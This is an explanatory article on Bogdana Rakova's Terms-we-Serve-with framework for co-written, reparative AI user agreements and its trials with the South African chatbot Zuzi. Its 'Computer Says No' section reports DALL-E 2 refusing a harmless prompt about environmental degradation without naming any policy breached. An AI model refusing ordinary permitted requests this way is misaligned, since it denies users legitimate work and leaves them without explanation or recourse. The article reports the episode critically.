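# Bogdana Rakova's Mozilla fellowship and the Terms-we-Serve-with framework

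## The fellowship and the problem with terms of service, 2022

Bogdana Rakova, an engineer and researcher, was a Senior Fellow in Trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, from 2022 to 2024. During the fellowship she developed Terms-we-Serve-with (TwSw) with Megan Ma, a legal scholar at Stanford, and Renee Shelby, a researcher at Google. TwSw is a framework for rewriting the terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines that govern dealings between a technology company and its users. Companies normally write these agreements alone, and users can accept them or go without the product. Under TwSw, the people affected by an AI system would help write the agreement, which would also give them ways to refuse the system, complain about it and obtain repair when it harms them. The three researchers tried the framework with one organisation,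 Kwanele, a South African startup that helps women and children report gender-based violence. *Terms-we-Serve-with*, their fullest account of the framework, calls it a starting point and leaves its application in particular fields to later work.

### The fellowship and its first plan

On 1 March 2022 Mozilla announced its first cohort of Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI, six people with up to two years each for a project. Abeba Birhane, for instance, planned to audit the large datasets behind AI models, and Apryl Williams planned to study how dating platforms' algorithms treat race. Rakova came mostly from industry. She had built AI models in Silicon Valley laboratories, including Samsung Research America, co-founded a company that applied AI to manufacturing, and worked as a research manager in the Responsible AI team of the consultancy Accenture. She had also held a fellowship at Partnership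 on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies and civil society groups together. During that fellowship, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* about which organisational structures help or hinder responsible AI work.

Rakova's plan for the fellowship was narrower than what came out of it. She meant to explore computational contracts, also called computable contracts, whose terms software can read and check. Such terms would let outsiders test whether a company was keeping its word, so users wouldn't have to trust the company's description of its own system. Mozilla's page on the project mentions "transparency-through-verification" and an open-source prototype. But these checks are useful only if a contract contains promises worth checking, and seven weeks after the announcement Rakova came across one that contained very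 few.

### "Computer Says No"

In April 2022 DALL-E 2, OpenAI's model for generating images from text, was a research project open to a small number of people. Danielle Baskin, an artist and a friend of Rakova's, had access and offered to run other people's prompts. Rakova first asked for DALL-E 2 painting its self-portrait and got a picture of a painting of a hill under a blue sky. When she then asked for the model's "feelings for environmental degradation", she got a message that the request might not follow OpenAI's content policy, with an invitation to try another.

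Rakova told the story on Mozilla's blog on 22 April, in a post called *Computer Says No*. She had checked the policy to find out which rule she had broken. It prohibited images that were not "G-rated" (fit for children, in the American film classification) or that could cause harm, and it listed eleven categories of violation, from hate and violence to deception and spam. The refusal gave no category, and several might have applied. The filter might have classified environmental degradation as a political topic or as climate misinformation, or linked the word "degradation" to harassment. Her only recourse was to email a general support address, which she compared to a black hole and was reluctant to use.

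Rakova said the refusal had done her no harm, and one rejected picture can't show how often the filter made mistakes. But OpenAI was not the only company whose users had trouble with appeals. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users about content moderation. Some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed struggled with the process. They often found no instructions for starting an appeal, and some never received a reply.

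Rakova ends the post by asking for four improvements, three of which address problems she met in the episode. She wanted better "contractual literacy", so that users know what they may and may not do with a model, because she had read the policy and still did not know. She wanted reporting mechanisms that carry information back to the people who build AI, where she had found a support address. She also wanted companies to work with civil society groups that have the expertise to act, having wondered who at OpenAI would count as an expert on her report. The fourth request, for closer attention to crisis zones and contested topics, is less closely related to the refused picture. Rakova also names Ma as her partner in exploring these issues through computational law, and appeals to the old legal ideal of a "meeting of the minds" between a company and its users.

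### What contract law asks of an agreement

Contract law requires mutual assent, also called a meeting of the minds, which means that both parties agree to the terms. It also requires consideration, the benefit each party receives in exchange for what it gives up. Both are easy to see in the sale of a bicycle, where the seller gets money, the buyer gets the bicycle, and each knows what they are giving up. Terms of service fit this pattern badly, because users know they gain the use of a product but seldom know what they give up for it. Rakova and colleagues conclude that users cannot give any reliable consideration, since they do not know what is being exchanged.

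Terms of service are also contracts of adhesion, in which one party sets the terms and the other can only accept or decline. A serious defence of such contracts is that a company with millions of customers cannot bargain with each of them. Economists also often treat the terms as part of the product. On that view, a clause the buyer never saw matters no more and no less than an unseen component.

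Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, takes the opposite view in *The Benefit of the Bargain*, a 2022 working paper whose abstract was posted on the blog of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Lemley argues that for most of history, a written document settled very little of a deal, and custom, the parties' expectations and the default rules of contract law settled the rest. Then one side's lawyers began to write long standard forms that displaced those defaults, and as the forms grew longer, customers had to do less to agree to them. Customers accepted a shrinkwrap licence by tearing open a box of software, and they accept a clickwrap licence by clicking a button. With browserwrap (lawyers usually write "browsewrap"), visiting a website is supposed to count as agreement, so visitors cannot see the terms before accepting them.

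Lemley's *Terms of Use*, an older article, found that every court to consider clickwrap had enforced it, after a decade in which judges had largely stopped asking for positive evidence of agreement. With browserwrap, virtually all the decisions that enforced the terms went against businesses, and virtually all the refusals protected consumers. When Rakova and her co-authors write that merely visiting a website constitutes agreement, they describe what companies assert more accurately than what courts made consumers honour in the cases Lemley surveyed. Their argument about consideration is a criticism of the law that courts evidently do not share either, since they routinely enforce clickwrap.

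Lemley proposes a presumption that standard forms cannot change the default rules. A company that wanted different terms would have to offer customers the defaults as well and persuade them to pick its own version, a requirement Lemley calls "actual choice". With TwSw, Rakova, Shelby and Ma start from the same complaint, but instead of only removing one-sided terms from the contract, they would add new ones and change who writes them.

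The difference matters most for people who never had a choice. Rakova and colleagues give the example of exam-proctoring software, which a university imposes on students to watch them during a test. A student may understand the risks and still have to use it. The software company deals directly with the university, and the student is not treated as a party to the terms, yet the student bears the consequences if the software mistakes a glance away from the screen for cheating. "Actual choice" would do little here, because the university would be choosing. Rakova had been in a much milder version of this position, since Baskin had the access to DALL-E 2.

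### Whether anyone reads the terms

The defence of standard contracts rests partly on the idea that customers could read the terms if they wanted to. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested what people do in practice by asking 543 undergraduates to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" option let participants accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% used it. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read at normal speed, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All participants then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms said that NameDrop would share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants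 missed these clauses.

*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a second experiment, run in June 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or other "redundant organ", so youth does not explain the behaviour. A better objection is that participants had little at stake, because the invitation described a pre-launch evaluation and said they could delete the account afterwards.

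Records of ordinary browsing largely answer that objection. The same article cites a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' sites in 2007 and found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that 0.22% of users who were shown cookie banners supplied by the firm illow.io between August 2022 and April 2023 clicked through to either the cookie policy or the privacy policy. The two rates are close despite being measured fifteen years apart, though they are not strictly comparable, because a cookie banner is a lesser commitment than a purchase or a new account.

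In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading the privacy policy of every website an American visits in a year would take 244 hours, or about thirty eight-hour working days, with a range of 181 to 304 hours. They multiplied the time needed to read one policy by the number of sites visited. The policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Nobody had counted how many different sites an American visits in a year, so they scaled up monthly figures from the audience-research firm Nielsen and arrived at 1,462.

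People often attribute a much larger figure, 76 working days, to them. TIME's *You'd Need 76 Work Days to Read All Your Privacy Policies* quotes it from Alexis Madrigal's calculation in *The Atlantic*, but it does not match the paper. Madrigal also gives a national total of 53.8 billion hours, which works out to about 243 hours for each of the 221 million Americans then online. The total would reach 76 days only if each policy took about 25 minutes to read.

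TechRadar's *You need a whole workweek every month to read privacy policies* reports a 2023 NordVPN estimate that the average policy is 6,938 words long and takes 29 minutes to read. For someone who visits 96 websites a month, reading every policy would take roughly one working week in every four. The arithmetic is sound, but NordVPN sells privacy software and has an interest in a high estimate, and its sample differs from the 2008 one.

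The evidence offers only modest hope that making the documents shorter and plainer would help. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) stressed that participants saw the policies as a nuisance on the way to something they wanted to do, an attitude that better drafting does not change. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) adds that even a perfectly clear disclosure fails if it sits under a heading that readers skip. This is the best argument for TwSw, in which some of the people affected negotiate the terms beforehand and the rest need not study them. But most users would not read a co-written agreement either, so they would depend on the drafters having represented them well.

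### Harm, contestability and repair

User agreements for computing systems mostly address the misuse of personal data, while TwSw addresses algorithmic harm in general. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines such harm as the adverse experiences that result from "a system's deployment and operation in the world". It identifies five types from a review of 172 articles and frameworks. Representational harms demean a group, as when a system reproduces a stereotype. Allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms arise when a product works worse for some groups than for others, as speech recognition can. The other two types are interpersonal harms, such as technology-enabled harassment, and harms to society at large. The list reflects what computing researchers had written about, which may not match what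 the people harmed consider most important.

Contestability is the ability to challenge an algorithmic decision or system, and writers disagree about how far it extends. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found agreement that contestability protects individuals, but none on what it consists of. In the narrowest reading, it is an appeal after a decision has been made, like the right European data protection law gives people against certain fully automated decisions. Broader approaches, including TwSw, would open the whole decision-making process to challenge, or involve affected people in designing the system so that fewer disputes arise.

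Redress is the corrected decision, compensation or apology that a harmed person obtains. A post on Mozilla's site about TwSw includes redress in its definition of contestability, but distinguishing the two is useful because a job applicant may win an appeal against a faulty screening program and get nothing for the months lost, and a company may pay compensation without changing the program.

Algorithmic reparation goes further than either. Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed in 2021 that algorithmic systems should identify and undo structural inequality, whereas the usual aim is to avoid adding to it. Williams, the fellow in Rakova's cohort who was studying dating platforms, presented the proposal to a US government committee in June 2022, according to Mozilla (2022). That same month, Rakova, Ma and Shelby (2022) published the first version of their framework, *Terms-we-Serve-with*,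 a short manifesto that opens with a quotation from the reparation paper. They extended the idea from algorithms to contracts, and in their later paper they define a "reparative user agreement" as one whose mechanisms allow and encourage the repair of algorithmic harm.

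## The five dimensions of the framework, 2022 to 2023

The manifesto of June 2022 gave a TwSw agreement five "dimensions": co-constitution, productive friction, veto power, verification and accountability. Under co-constitution, marginalised communities and other stakeholders help draft the agreement, and the company rewards them for it. Productive friction means the agreement leaves room for conflict, so people can discuss harms safely and organise around them. Veto power is the vaguest of the five. Rakova and colleagues connect it with how harm unfolds over time and ask for mechanisms that allow a veto, but they don't describe any. Verification gives outsiders open-source tools for testing whether the company keeps to the agreement. Accountability means mediation built around apology, in a "Forgiveness Forum", because going to court is slow and opaque.

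Some of this came from *Dynamic Algorithmic Service Agreements Perspective* (Rakova and Kahn, 2019), a paper Rakova co-wrote while at Accenture. Rakova and Kahn criticised terms of service for leaving no room for co-constitution or friction. They proposed agreements made up of scripts, small programs that run on each output of an AI system and test it for some property. On a service that recommends films or news, a script could measure how much effort users must make before the system notices that their tastes have changed, and warn them when the figure passes a threshold. A school board could write a script to check that recommendations suited its pupils' ages. Another script could try to work out a user's identity from the recommendations, to test whether the company had anonymised the data. Rakova and Kahn left prototypes to future work.

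### MetaForest

The manifesto's worked example is MetaForest, an invented company that restores ecosystems with machine learning and drones. It has adopted TwSw because it is concerned about the wider effects of its systems. It drafts its agreement in workshops that reward community members for their knowledge. Any later change needs approval in further workshops with local communities, policymakers and others, whereas a company can often change ordinary terms of service without telling users directly. The agreement also specifies when MetaForest must retire a machine-learning model, for example when the ecosystem has changed and the model has become biased.

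These two rules are the strongest in the manifesto, since they would bind the company even against its wishes. But nobody in the example refuses a change, and Rakova and colleagues don't say what happens if the policymakers approve one and the villagers object. MetaForest's version of accountability includes no apology, which is unexpected after the talk of forgiveness. Instead, the company builds tools to help local people uphold legal personhood for rivers and mountains, and it adopts a data licence from a Māori community under which the benefits of a community's data flow back to that community.

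The example covers verification in the most detail. One of MetaForest's models uses satellite and drone images to help landowners sell carbon credits, which correspond to the emissions they save by keeping their land healthy. A regulatory mechanism must validate the credits before brokers can sell them. A model that reproduced old inequities could cost farmers in the Global South money. Under the TwSw agreement, a computable contract would run automatically on each of the model's recommendations. Farmers could also report estimates they thought unfair.

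Surden's *Computable Contracts* (2012) had described such contracts a decade earlier. Surden writes in the abstract, reprinted in Adams Drafting's *Computable Contracts?*, that computers can make a first assessment of compliance and that economically important industries were already using the method. Researchers at CodeX, the Stanford centre where Ma was a fellow, were designing a language for writing these contracts. Stanford Law School's *Contract Definition Language* (2021) explains that authors define higher-level concepts in terms of lower-level ones. For instance, a "fair" carbon estimate might be defined as one within 10% of a ground survey, a condition that software can check.

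A smart contract, by contrast, carries out a deal. *Smart contracts*, by De Filippi, Wray and Sileno, traces the idea to Nick Szabo, who compared it to a vending machine, which hands over the goods once the right coins are inserted, so neither side has to trust the other. Carbon markets already use smart contracts for transactions. Suppose MetaForest's model credited a farmer with 80 tonnes of carbon when the land had saved 100. A smart contract would immediately pay for 80. A computable contract with the 10% rule would flag the estimate, and people would then have to decide what to do.

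The check works only if somebody knows the true figure of 100, and satellites are used partly because ground surveys are expensive. It could also miss the inequity that the manifesto warns about. If every farm in one region came out 8% too low, each estimate would pass, but the farmers there would still lose money as a group. The contract would have to compare many recommendations to catch this, but the one described in the manifesto runs on individual recommendations.

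### Who writes the agreement

Rakova and colleagues published the fuller theory in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2023. They kept the term co-constitution, changed productive friction to "addressing frictions", and replaced veto power with refusal, verification with complaint, and accountability with disclosure-centered mediation. Each dimension comes with "reflexive questions" for a team to discuss, a version of which appears in an earlier Mozilla post.

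Under co-constitution, a company would pay people affected by its system to help draft the agreement, starting with communities that already face systemic inequality. The drafters would decide what the system is for and how the company should respond when the system does harm. This would replace drafting by the company alone and what Rakova and colleagues call "proxies of consent", such as a click that stands in for agreement. The idea comes from participatory design, in which future users help design a technology, and from legal design, which applies similar methods to law. One reflexive question is whether the system could affect people who haven't been invited to take part, such as unintended users.

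The article cites work by Zev Eigen, a legal scholar, as evidence that participation changes how people treat a contract. It reports that people who could change even one term engaged actively with the contract. The closest match is an online experiment in Eigen's *When and Why Individuals Obey Contracts* (2012), which studied people whose contract included an undesirable task. Eigen varied whether they had notice of the term and whether they had any part in negotiating it. He later urged them to continue the task, using legal, moral, social or instrumental arguments. His doctoral thesis, *The Behavioral Theory of Contract* (2009), apparently describes the same experiment, for which Twentieth Century Fox donated 3,000 DVDs to send to participants. People who had seen and chosen the term were more likely to do what it required. Moral appeals worked best, and a legal threat did no better than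 a plain request to people who had signed nothing.

In the experiment, people who had a small say in a contract kept to it more often, which is also what a company wants from its customers. This doesn't show that their say made the terms fairer, and a cynical company could conclude that it should offer one trivial choice and change nothing else. The article's reference list gives a different paper from the same year, Eigen's *Experimental Evidence of the Relationship between Reading the Fine Print and Performance*, which offers even less support. It found that people spent almost three times as long reviewing a contract when they had less information from elsewhere, and that longer review was associated with better performance.

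A more basic objection is that participation can be exploitative. Sloane, Moss and colleagues argued in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies may extract work from participants or consult them for show, which they called "participation-washing". Birhane and colleagues raised similar concerns in *Power to the People?* (2022). Rakova, Shelby and Ma cite both papers and largely agree. They add that some people cannot get to the places where consultation happens, and that taking part can be dangerous for others, such as undocumented migrants. In response, they propose paying participants and organising the process around the needs of marginalised people.

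Payment addresses the complaint about free labour but does little to prevent consultation for show, since a company can pay for advice and then ignore it. MetaForest's rule that communities must approve changes would have addressed that problem better, but the 2023 article has no equivalent.

### Friction and the ontology of harms

Rakova and colleagues use "friction" to mean both conflict between stakeholders and what happens when people encounter a system that fails. They ask companies to work with affected communities to look for both kinds before and after launch, and to deliberately add some friction through prompts that slow users down. They challenge the clause in which users agree not to hold the company liable when the product malfunctions. They draw on critical design, which uses invented objects to provoke argument about social norms, and on disabled activists who use technology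 to expose barriers in buildings and streets. One of the questions for this dimension is how different stakeholders experience a failure of the system.

Rakova's own account of friction, in a post for Mozilla, starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. AI developers try to make their products frictionless, which suits fast thinking, but she would like some designs to encourage slow thinking. Her examples include Twitter's prompt to read an article before sharing it and Apple's weekly screen-time report. She also wants to investigate whether friction between teams inside a company, such as those that build models and those that handle user safety, reappears as friction for users. This extends the computer scientist Melvin Conway's remark that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication.

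However, Rakova counts terms of service and cookie banners as friction too, and most people in the studies by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch continued past the terms without taking them in. An interruption alone evidently doesn't make people reflect. The same problem affects her later suggestion, in *Engaging on Responsible AI terms* (Rakova, 2023), that users should be able to negotiate their terms individually. She accepts that this will slow them down and argues that it could build trust if the company plans for it, but she offers no test of the idea.

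The Mozilla post also proposes an ontology, meaning a structured vocabulary that software can process, for recording conflicts between people's values and an AI system. Each record would state the system's inputs and outputs for the task, the harm the person perceived, using the five types identified by Shelby and colleagues, and the system's internal state, including its model of the world, of itself and of others. If speech recognition kept failing on one speaker's accent, the record might contain the audio, the faulty transcript and the label "quality-of-service harm". The speaker could supply all of that but would have no access to the internal state, and even the company might struggle to describe a large language model's "model of the world". By October 2023 Rakova was describing a more manageable ontology that covered failures as users perceive them.

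### From veto to refusal

The refusal dimension is based on Ruha Benjamin's idea of informed refusal. Institutions that ask for informed consent explain what they intend to do and generally expect people to agree, but Benjamin wants them to expect that people may well decline. For a company, this means replacing the single click that covers everything from then on with an agreement that includes ways to refuse, even after the user has signed up. Rakova and colleagues add that refusal should go along with a search for fair alternatives. For example, a student's right to refuse exam-proctoring software is of little use unless the university offers another way to sit the exam.

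The change from veto power to refusal was substantive. A student who refuses the software is exempt from it, but the rest of the class is still subject to it. With a veto, students could have had it withdrawn for everyone, much as a model could be retired under MetaForest's agreement. The 2023 article does allow for collective refusal, and gives as examples community-led audits and bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find faults. But bug bounty participants help the company improve the system, so it is a stretch to call this refusal.

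Rakova already used the new name in a 2023 workshop paper she wrote alone. The questions in the Mozilla post still come under "veto power", and they are mostly about which user feedback would help people oversee the AI, who needs to see it, and who should not. None is about who has the authority to switch the system off.

### Complaint, and what happened to the prototype

Under the complaint dimension, a company would agree in advance how to respond to reports of harm. People could use open-source tools to send these reports to archives run by trusted third parties. At present they usually have to rely on the company's own feedback form or a public app review. The idea comes from *Complaint!* (2021), in which the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed treats complaints as evidence about an institution. For Ahmed, a formal complaint always has an underlying cause, and an organisation's response shows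 how far it is willing to look for it. A reflexive question for this dimension is what prevents the people who build AI from "hearing" complaints.

Complaint replaced the manifesto's verification, and the computable contract disappeared. In the first Mozilla post, the three researchers were still "evaluating" such contracts. Rakova's post on friction mentions a prototype being built for large language models, in connection with the ontology. At the end of 2022, Mozilla's *A reflection on 2022* (2022) described the technical side of TwSw as a framework for reporting and documenting harms. The 2023 article doesn't mention computable contracts, although in September of that year Mozilla (2023) still referred to "computational and legal agreements".

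Rakova's Mozilla fellowship profile, *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*, lists a 2024 essay by her and still describes her as building an open-source prototype that uses computable contracts, but it does not link to any code. The prototype was apparently never released, and Mozilla does not seem to have announced that the work had stopped.

The substitution has a drawback that Rakova and Kahn had pointed out in 2019, which is that people may not know in advance that an algorithm will discriminate against them. Many may not find out afterwards either. A farmer whose carbon credits come out 20% too low has no reason to complain unless they learn that a neighbour with similar land got more. An automatic check doesn't depend on anyone noticing. But complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought of when writing the checks, and a startup can set up a complaints process much sooner than it can turn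 "fair" into code.

### Apology and the evidence from medicine

With disclosure-centered mediation, a company would tell users that it uses AI and what might go wrong. When harm occurred, it would admit the error, apologise, and work towards a settlement through a neutral mediator chosen by both sides. Rakova and colleagues propose using this to rework the dispute-resolution and limitation-of-liability clauses in terms of service. They don't think disclosure is enough, because the organisation usually decides what to disclose and lay people have to trust it. The reflexive questions include what a company needs to disclose, and to whom.

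The article takes medicine as its model, where patients and doctors both say they want explanation and apology after an error. It relies on *Apologies and Medical Error* (2009), a review by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt. Many American states had already passed laws that prevent lawyers from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, in the hope that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested the effects of these laws using eight years of claims from a large malpractice insurer. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. For surgeons, they made no substantial difference. One likely reason for the increases is that an apology can tell patients about an error they would otherwise never have discovered.

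Hospital programmes that combine apology with an investigation and an offer of compensation have done better. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's health system before and after it adopted such a programme. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had programmes with similar hospitals that had none. They found improved trends in new claims and legal costs at some of the four and worse trends at none.

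This evidence favours the more demanding version of the proposal, in which apology comes with money and an inquiry into what went wrong. Rakova and colleagues moved in that direction. The manifesto included the Forgiveness Forum, but in the 2023 article they drop the name and concede that "justice requires more than an apology", including material resources, laws and institutions that can guarantee the harm won't happen again. In a post for Mozilla, Rakova writes that disclosure is not meant to avoid accountability. But the 2023 article doesn't say how much a company should pay or who could make it pay.

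The comparison with medicine has limits. The hospital studies mostly measured claims and costs, so they are much better evidence of whether hospitals can afford candour than of whether patients felt that anyone had put things right. A hospital also knows which patient it injured, whereas a company whose model has treated thousands of people slightly worse than others may have to find out who they are before it can apologise.

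## The Kwanele workshop and the draft contract clauses

Kwanele – Bringing Women Justice, the organisation that tried TwSw, was a small South African non-profit, although Rakova and colleagues call it a startup. Its founder, Leonora Tima, began work on a reporting app after someone killed her pregnant 19-year-old relative near Cape Town in 2020. No news outlet covered the death, according to the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*. Kwanele's staff supported survivors of gender-based violence one at a time over WhatsApp, but they could not help everyone or work through the night. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) gives these limits as the reason for building a chatbot.

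The team wanted the chatbot to act as a legal analyst, a crisis social worker and a therapist. It would explain legislation such as the Protection from Harassment Act, guide people through reporting violence and finding help, and talk with people in distress. Mistakes in the legal explanations are the easiest to find because a lawyer can check them against the statute, whereas the only sign of a bad reply to someone in distress may be that the person stops typing.

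### The first workshop

Rakova and colleagues recruited 15 experts in AI transparency and accountability through Mozilla's Trustworthy AI Working Group, choosing them for their knowledge rather than at random. The participants included Kwanele staff, academics, policymakers and people from civil society. They met online and split into five groups, one for each dimension of the framework. Each group talked for an hour while a moderator took notes. The sessions used design fiction, in which people discuss an imagined product to work out how it might affect its users. The researchers then sorted the notes into recurring themes.

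The workshop probably took place between mid-2022 and early 2023, though no date is given. One group was still called "veto power", a name the framework used in June 2022 and dropped in the 2023 article. MozFest (2023), Mozilla's annual festival, listed Kwanele among the projects of the working group's third cohort.

It produced five recommendations. User agreements should replace the single yes-or-no click with scenarios that show people what they are agreeing to. People harmed by the chatbot should have a clear way to reach a person who can act, and it should suit people with different needs. Staff should follow set steps for complaints, confirming the report, recognising and acknowledging the harm, and following up with the user. The interface should be compassionate and open about what it does. The frontline workers who read users' reports should have a better channel to the people who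 build the product.

Rakova describes some of the discussion behind these points in her account for the Mozilla Foundation. Participants thought that users could feel alienated if the chatbot failed to understand them. They wanted users to know that the chatbot was automated and that it could put them in touch with local social workers. They also imagined self-care reminders and warnings about who would receive a user's data. The veto-power group discussed bias in language models and what data might go to the police, but Rakova describes no mechanism for exercising a veto.

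The recommendations are sensible, but the workshop is weak evidence for the framework. The 15 participants were split into five groups of about three. Survivors do not appear as a participant group, although some participants may have been survivors. No other group discussed the same chatbot without the five dimensions, so it is impossible to tell whether the framework produced the recommendations or whether any 15 knowledgeable people would have made them. The organisers also gave each group questions about its own dimension, and one session was about complaints, which made a recommendation for a complaints process likely.

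The article does not report that the participants wrote an agreement. Rakova and colleagues say that the five interventions need to be explicit in user agreements and that Kwanele had taken steps towards putting them into practice, but they don't describe those steps.

### Survivors try the chatbot

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Rakova and Kwanele ran a second round of workshops with the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab at Data & Society, a research institute, and a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. The workshops assessed the likely effects of Zuzi, a working prototype of a web-based chatbot that ran on a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4. This round came much closer to the chatbot's intended users, with 27 participants who included six survivors, eight social workers and service providers, and two members of the police.

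They met online twice, for two hours each time. In the first session they wrote scenarios about a fictional survivor who turns to the chatbot, imagined what she would ask and what answers would help her, and discussed what could go wrong. In the second they made up their own characters and put their questions to Zuzi. The fictional characters let people draw on painful experience without having to tell their own stories.

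Data & Society reports that the chatbot, Zuzi, sometimes looped or gave irrelevant answers, and that it struggled with slang and some languages. It also contradicted itself on privacy, telling users not to share personal details and then asking where they were. One person felt retraumatised by questions that resembled a police interrogation. Others found the advice to "talk to someone you trust" condescending, because many survivors have no such person. Participants also pointed out that an abuser might check the phone or delete the conversation. Some liked the chatbot, and one compared it to an older sister with legal knowledge.

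The participants asked how users could report errors and unsafe replies as they happened, and what Kwanele would do with the reports. The first workshop had recommended a process for this. Kwanele was still exploring how to add a feedback feature to the interface, although, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluating LLMs through a federated scenario writing approach*, it had used TwSw in the early design of its prototype.

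Kwanele's team mainly wanted feedback that its developers could use to improve the model. It committed to modest changes, such as more accurate definitions of abuse and consent, and discussed collecting less location data, but made no formal changes during the assessment. Some participants had doubted whether a chatbot was the right tool, and Data & Society concluded that the developers may not have been prepared for that question. The assessment was limited because it took place in English and left out children and rural survivors outside Kwanele's network.

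Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* compares this pilot with two others, in San José and San Francisco. It concludes that such assessments have influence when backed by outside pressure, such as news coverage or a legal mandate, and otherwise risk becoming symbolic. This is a good argument for putting a workshop's recommendations into a contract, which is one source of such pressure. Kwanele could have changed nothing after hearing from its participants, and none of them would have had a claim against it.

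### From Kwanele to GRIT

By July 2024 Kwanele had renamed its app Gender Rights in Tech, or GRIT, a name the organisation now uses too. Julius (2024) reported in *GRIT introduces AI chatbot to UCT staff and students* that the organisation presented its chatbot, Zuzi, at the University of Cape Town that month. Zuzi has had several launches. Nakana's *AI chatbot Zuzi helps GBV survivors*, written when the organisation was still called Kwanele, describes the chatbot as already available in its app. The Paris Peace Forum's *Zuzi AI* (2025) lists it on WhatsApp, Facebook and the web. In November 2025 the BBC reported that Zuzi would become available in the GRIT app that month.

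The published user figures are for the app, whose main features are a panic button and a vault for storing evidence. TimesLIVE's *Almost 10k downloads for a new GBV victim app to store evidence* (2024) reported the download figure in its title in September 2024. The Citizen's *GBV* reported 12,000 users in early 2025. By November, GRIT's team had told the BBC that the app had 13,000 users and had received about 10,000 requests for help in September. These figures don't show how many people use Zuzi or how good its advice is.

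In March 2026, GRIT's App Store listing matched some of the first workshop's recommendations better than others. GRIT identified Zuzi as an AI chatbot, described it as trauma-informed and offered referrals to local services. Nakana had earlier reported that users could be transferred to a human on request. These features resemble the recommendations on compassion, disclosure and escalation. But the listing included nothing like the scenarios that were meant to replace the yes-or-no click. It advertised a tool for reporting misuse of power by officials and service providers, but no equivalent for complaints about Zuzi.

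GRIT does learn from its users in other ways. Tima says in Trialogue's *Gender responsive monitoring and evaluation in feminist tech spaces* that her team looks at emotional tone, questions people keep asking and the points where they go silent. This may well catch failures that nobody would report, such as a bad reply after which someone stops typing. However, somebody has to analyse the conversations, and GRIT promises in its listing that these "remain completely confidential". A user would want to know who does the analysis and what they can see, and the place to settle this is the user agreement, since the listing is advertising.

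GRIT attributes its design to its own fieldwork, which included asking more than 800 people how they used their phones to talk about violence. An organisation that works with survivors could also easily decide on a compassionate chatbot without a framework, so crediting TwSw with these features would be a mistake.

### The clauses of October 2023

Rakova had meanwhile tried the framework with other groups. She mentored startups building models like ChatGPT for gender equity and healthcare, and led a workshop called "Prototyping Social Norms and Agreements in Responsible AI" at Mozilla's Responsible AI Challenge in 2023, according to the Mozilla Foundation. She says this work helped refine a set of model clauses, which she published through CodeX at Stanford that October. She doesn't describe what the participants drafted.

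The clauses are the closest thing to a TwSw contract. Rakova presents them as starting points, so it would be unfair to judge them as finished legal drafting, but they do show how the framework's ideas look when written as obligations.

Under the first clause, users "should voice any perceived experiences of harms", and the company promises that an independent outside forum will verify and review their reports. The draft leaves the forum's name blank. This is an improvement on a support address that nobody seems to read. But the forum can't order the company to do anything, and its review has no deadline. The company also doesn't promise to reply to the user, although the workshop recommended following up. It would also matter a great deal who paid for the forum and appointed its members.

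### One claim under two contracts

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot like Zuzi how to get a protection order against her partner. It tells her that she must first lay a criminal charge, which South African law does not require. She is afraid to go to the police, so she waits. Three weeks later he attacks her, and the attack costs her R18,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

Under many ordinary terms of service, her claim would fail at the start because she would have agreed not to hold the company liable. (Rakova and colleagues call such terms indemnification clauses, though an indemnity is strictly a promise to cover someone else's losses.) Other terms put the risk on the user more generally. The terms of the Gruntify app, which is unrelated to GRIT, make the user "responsible for your use of the Services, and any consequences thereof". The law may override some of these terms. South Africa's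 Consumer Protection Act of 2008, for instance, does not let suppliers exclude liability for gross negligence. That ban does not cover ordinary carelessness, however, and it is unclear how far the Act applies to a free service from a non-profit.

Rakova's version begins like a standard clause, listing the kinds of damages the company will not be liable for, including indirect, consequential and punitive damages. It then limits the exclusion to cases where there is "no demonstrable harm, either indirect or direct, shown". The woman can show an injury and R18,000 in losses, so the exclusion would not apply to her.

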